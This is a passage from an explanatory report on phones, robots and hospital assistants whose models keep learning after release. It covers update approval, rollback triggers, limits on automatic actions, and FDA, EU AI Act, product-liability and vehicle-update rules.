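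None of these experiments updated a generative model. In the language tests, the layer that changed had only thousands of weights, while the phone's adapter has 15 million across many layers. The worst-case estimates become looser as networks get deeper, and the team warns that the early layers may be effectively frozen. They suggest, but did not test, that a maker could one day publish a certified region within which customers may safely tune a large model.

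Even a much larger certified region would protect only the chosen property on the chosen kind of data. A guarantee of 90 per cent accuracy on English hate speech doesn't cover Polish, and it would still hold if all the errors fell on one type of abuse. If φ comes from a safety classifier, the classifier's mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

### Who approves the update

A maker can let each phone accept or reject its own updates, approve every update centrally, or approve a range of changes in advance and let phones accept updates within that range.

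| | Phone decides alone | Maker approves each update | Maker approves a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | Nothing | The adapter | Nothing, or a blurred summary |
| Tests for each update | Small | Large | Small, after large tests before release |
| Works offline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Local tests miss rare faults | Privacy and cost | The approved range may be wrong |

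Central approval allows the strongest tests. The maker can keep its test prompts off the phone, use a judge far too large for a phone and notice the same fault in many adapters. But an adapter can reveal something about the messages it was trained on. A million phones would also upload 30 TB in each round, at 30 MB per adapter. Sending only the phone's answers to the test prompts would protect privacy better, but the maker would then have to send the prompts to the phone. Central approval makes more sense for a company with 200 robots in its own warehouses, where one round would be 6 GB and the data may not be personal.

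A maker-approved range suits the reply-drafting phone best. The maker would fix the adapter's size, the layers it can change, the learning rate, the kinds of training data and the limits on changed decisions. It would test that range before release by training adapters on volunteers' messages. Some regulators already accept changes that a manufacturer specified in advance. Each phone would still run its own gate, because volunteers can't represent every owner. The maker also needs a way to switch off the adapters on all phones if it finds a fault in the training software.

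### Switching over and rolling back

A phone should switch versions in a single step, so that a crash can't leave it with parts of both. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* switches to a candidate only if the version in use is still the one the gate tested it against. The gate also checks that the program serving answers reports the right adapter, and reruns up to eight test tasks on it. At least 75 per cent of the new answers must match the earlier ones. These checks catch cases where the gate tests one file and the device loads another.

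The maker should write the rollback triggers before the first update, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards. For the reply-drafting phone, they could be:

| Trigger | Version to restore |
|---|---|
| The model fails a fixed safety prompt that the reference release passes, and fails it again on a second run | Reference release |
| The share of drafts sent unedited falls 10 points below its usual level over a week | Previous accepted version |
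| The phone finds planted text in the training data | Latest version trained before that text arrived |
| The owner uses the off switch | Reference release |

A threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the owner usually sends half the drafts unedited and receives 210 drafts a week. Random variation would typically move the weekly share by 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a fall of 10 points would occur by chance in about one week in 500. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because a busy week or one long argument affects many drafts at once.

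After a safety failure, the phone should return to the reference release by switching the adapter off, because the previous adapter may have had the same undetected fault. Keeping three older adapters for other cases would take about 90 MB. The phone should also set aside the messages that produced the rejected version, as it would after a poisoning attack.

After the maker replaces the base model, the phone can't return to an older adapter unless it also keeps the old base weights, which take up about 1.7 GB. It is simpler to start with the new reference release and retrieval memory, then add a new personal adapter once it has passed the gate.

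### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring old weights doesn't recall messages that have already been sent. The owner of the reply-drafting phone reads each draft before pressing send, which is a strong safeguard. If the maker allowed the phone to reply automatically, a fault that took a week to trigger a rollback could affect 210 messages. People would answer them, and those answers could enter the retrieval store or lead to later training data. The phone would have to trace and remove that text too, and the owner might have to apologise to several people.

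Abbas and colleagues recommend separating the model that writes text from the mechanism that authorises actions. In their example, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. Similarly, a phone could draft a reply to an invitation but would need the owner's approval to accept it. The maker should decide which actions need the check, and the check should not depend on the adapter. A new version could be limited to drafting at first, then regain permission for low-risk actions after a period without faults.

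Physical actions are harder to test without carrying them out. A robot can record what a candidate model would have done at one moment, but a different movement would have left the cup somewhere else and the cameras showing a different scene. The recording can therefore test single decisions but not whole tasks. Conversations have the same limitation, because the user might have answered a different draft differently.

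A candidate update for a robot should be tested on recorded data, then in a simulator, then in slow movements in an empty area, and only then in normal work. Limits on speed, force and reach must stay active throughout. The robot should switch versions or roll back only when it is stationary and holding nothing, because doing so in the middle of a movement could make it drop a load. Its off switch should bring it to a safe stop that keeps a raised arm from falling.

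## What the law asks of products that keep learning

An update gate may satisfy a maker that a changed model is fit to use, but the makers of some products also have to satisfy a regulator. Product law is mostly designed for makers who test a product, sell it and then change it only occasionally. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have adapted these rules to learning products by letting the maker describe future changes before the product goes on sale. European liability law also makes it hard for a maker to blame a defect on something the product learned later.

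### Medical devices that change to a plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes that need for the changes it lists. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews them together. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

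FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from each. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
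3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker is expected to record the failure and not put the version into use. If the maker departs from its plan, the device is generally considered legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

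One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original device's share. If the original caught 95 per cent and the margin were 2 points, every later version would have to catch at least 93 per cent. FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with the one before it, so the monitor needs the same two comparisons as the reply-drafting phone.

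In a second version of the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan didn't cover prediction, so the maker needs a new authorization. A model that learns in the field could easily pick up an ability that nobody planned, and under this approach the maker has to go back to the regulator before claiming even a useful one.

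### Automatic and local changes

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA says it "will consider" plans that include these changes, notes that they add complexity, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what an automatic update may do. Makers must also state in the plan how often updates will happen, which could be once a year or continuously.

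Devices may also change differently in different places, but the plan has to say which local conditions justify a change. FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and installs the model only at those sites. The plan covers this change, but if the maker has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in the protocol, the change needs a new submission.

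Local testing may be harder than the legal wording suggests. A hospital might want evidence that its own version of the monitor still catches at least 93 per cent of emergencies. Even if the measured rate is 95 per cent, the test needs about 320 real emergencies to rule out a true rate below 93 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A hospital that sees 20 a month would take 16 months to collect them. A maker could pool cases from several hospitals, but the result would be weaker evidence about the version at any one of them.

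Version labels are another difficulty. Devices that carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version or model, and FDA wants the labelling to describe changes specific to a site. This is manageable for ten hospitals with yearly updates, but it is hard to see how it would work for thousands of devices that each change every night.

### Has anyone authorized such a device?

Reports conflict on whether FDA has authorized a device that uses a generative model. In June 2026 UpDoc (2026), a California company, announced what it called the first clearance of medical software with language models that talk to patients. The company says its system can adjust a diabetic patient's insulin within limits that a doctor has approved. Yet MedTech Dive reported later in the year that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if FDA cleared the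 dosing function and the language model only handles the conversation, but neither account establishes that.

FDA has also given its Breakthrough designation to two generative tools, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft chest X-ray reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the designation speeds up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

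None of these companies is known to let its model train itself in use. It is less clear whether any other kind of authorized device trains itself. In all of FDA's worked examples, the manufacturer makes the change rather than the device retraining itself.

The FDA is still deciding what to require of generative devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Covington stresses is neither draft guidance nor proposed policy. Formal rules could be months or years away. By November, patients, doctors and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

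*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) asks whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. This would suit a learning device, because tests before release can't cover every later version. Lenz says earlier guidance allowed this trade, but FDA has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also identifies a gap in the quality rules, which require new checks when a maker changes the design. A generative device may change continuously, or perform worse, without any distinct change to trigger a check. She thinks predetermined plans could help, but the quality rules may also need updating.

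Freezing the weights might not avoid these questions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval and guardrails among the ways a device can evolve. A hospital assistant that learns only by adding records to its retrieval memory may therefore need a plan too.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the maker) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment.

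Three articles matter most for a system that keeps learning:

- Article 15 requires the provider to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. A hospital assistant would create one if doctors accepted its suggested doses, the doses went into patients' records, and the assistant then trained on those records.
- Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
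- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts a learning system's changes if the provider fixed them in advance and described them, along with their effect on performance, in the technical documentation.

The exemption in Article 43 works much like the FDA's plan. The main uncertainty is how precise the description of the planned changes has to be. "The assistant will adapt to local practice" would presumably be too vague, since almost any change would fit it. A list of permitted data, trainable layers and limits on changed decisions would be easier to check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a certified region of weights could serve as safety evidence for regulators. Such a region would certainly be precise, but their method has not yet been tested on generative models.

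A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. The Act does not specify whether a system's own updates to its weights count as a design change.

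In December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the Act's requirements to medical devices through medical-device law instead of directly. A maker planning for 2028 needs to follow both sets of rules.

### Liability for what a product learns

The AI Act sets duties for makers but doesn't give people who are harmed a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, so details may differ.

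A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. This defence would cover faulty weights that a device learns after sale, but the directive rules it out if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the maker's control. Control includes changes that the maker authorizes someone else to make, and it lasts for as long as the maker can supply updates. A maker that designs the training program, sets its limits and can switch it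 off remotely will struggle to argue that the resulting adapter was outside its control.

According to the preamble, continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. The product counts as newly placed on the market when the modification is made, which restarts the ten-year period for bringing most claims.

The directive covers only injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are among the more likely harms from a model that writes text. Victims of these harms would have to rely on other laws.

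### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, though not in the United States. A manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates. For each update, it has to record the software versions involved, identify the vehicles that will receive it, and check whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need further approval before release. The manufacturer also has to protect updates from tampering. For updates sent over the air, it must inform the user, ensure the vehicle has enough power to finish, and ensure the vehicle returns to the previous version or a safe state if installation fails.

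Much of this resembles a good update routine for any learning device. But the regulation describes an update as a package that updates software to a new version, which the manufacturer can identify and match to a group of vehicles. A driving model that trained itself would produce a different version in every car without any package, and the manufacturer would not have examined any of these versions. The regulation also has no equivalent of the advance plans in the medical rules.

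It therefore fits a manufacturer that collects data from its cars, trains one model centrally, tests it and sends it out, but fits poorly with a car whose steering or braking model changes overnight in the garage. A voice assistant that learns its driver's favourite destinations would be easier to accommodate, provided the manufacturer can show that the assistant does not affect the approved systems.

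### The reply-drafting phone

Most of these rules don't apply to the reply-drafting phone. It isn't a medical device, and drafting personal messages is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so neither FDA nor Article 43 requires its maker to plan changes in advance. That would change if the maker sold the same software for, say, deciding which job applicants to interview. The Act places no duties on the phone's owner as a user, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

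The maker is still responsible for the changed version under the liability directive. Suppose a relative asks the owner about some tablets. The model drafts "yes, take two of the white ones", the owner sends it, and the relative falls ill. The relative could claim against the maker, and the owner's part in sending the message would not reduce what the maker owes the relative. But the claim might well fail, because the maker could argue that people can't expect a drafting tool to give accurate information about medicines, and that showing every draft to the owner was a reasonable safeguard. That argument would be much weaker if the phone sent replies automatically.

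If the model instead gave a bank code to a thief, the stolen money would probably count as financial loss, which the directive does not cover. If another company's app did the training, that company would be the first to be held liable for the app. In the United States, state law governs these claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

### The hospital assistant

The second case is an assistant that recommends drug doses and retrains an adapter each month on one hospital's records. In the United States, the maker would probably need FDA authorization for the device and a plan that covers automatic, local changes. Covington reports that FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device, even when the underlying language model comes from another company.

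In the EU, the assistant would probably count as high-risk. Responsibility for a changed version then depends on who changed it and whether the maker had planned for the change. The table assumes that the AI Act's duties for medical devices have taken effect.

| How the assistant changed | Answerable under the AI Act | Liable for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| It learned automatically, within the documented limits | Maker | Maker |
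| It learned automatically, beyond those limits | Maker, which may need a new assessment | Maker |
| The hospital retrained it with the maker's permission | Maker if the change was planned, otherwise probably the hospital | Maker |
| The hospital changed it substantially without permission | Hospital | Probably the hospital |

A hospital that makes its own substantial modification becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. Few hospitals could do that work, so a sensible contract would state exactly which settings and data the hospital may change. In every row, the hospital and its doctors can also face ordinary negligence claims, for instance if a doctor follows an obviously wrong dose recommendation.

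Whoever is liable will need to know which version gave the advice. Under the directive, a court can order a maker to disclose evidence once a patient has made a plausible case, and it will presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. A maker that overwrites each adapter with the next might be unable to defend the version that gave the advice. Ten years of 30 MB adapters would take up 3.6 GB per hospital if they were made monthly, and about 110 GB if they were made nightly. Deletion is a harder problem than storage, because old adapters may contain traces of patients' records that the hospital has to delete.
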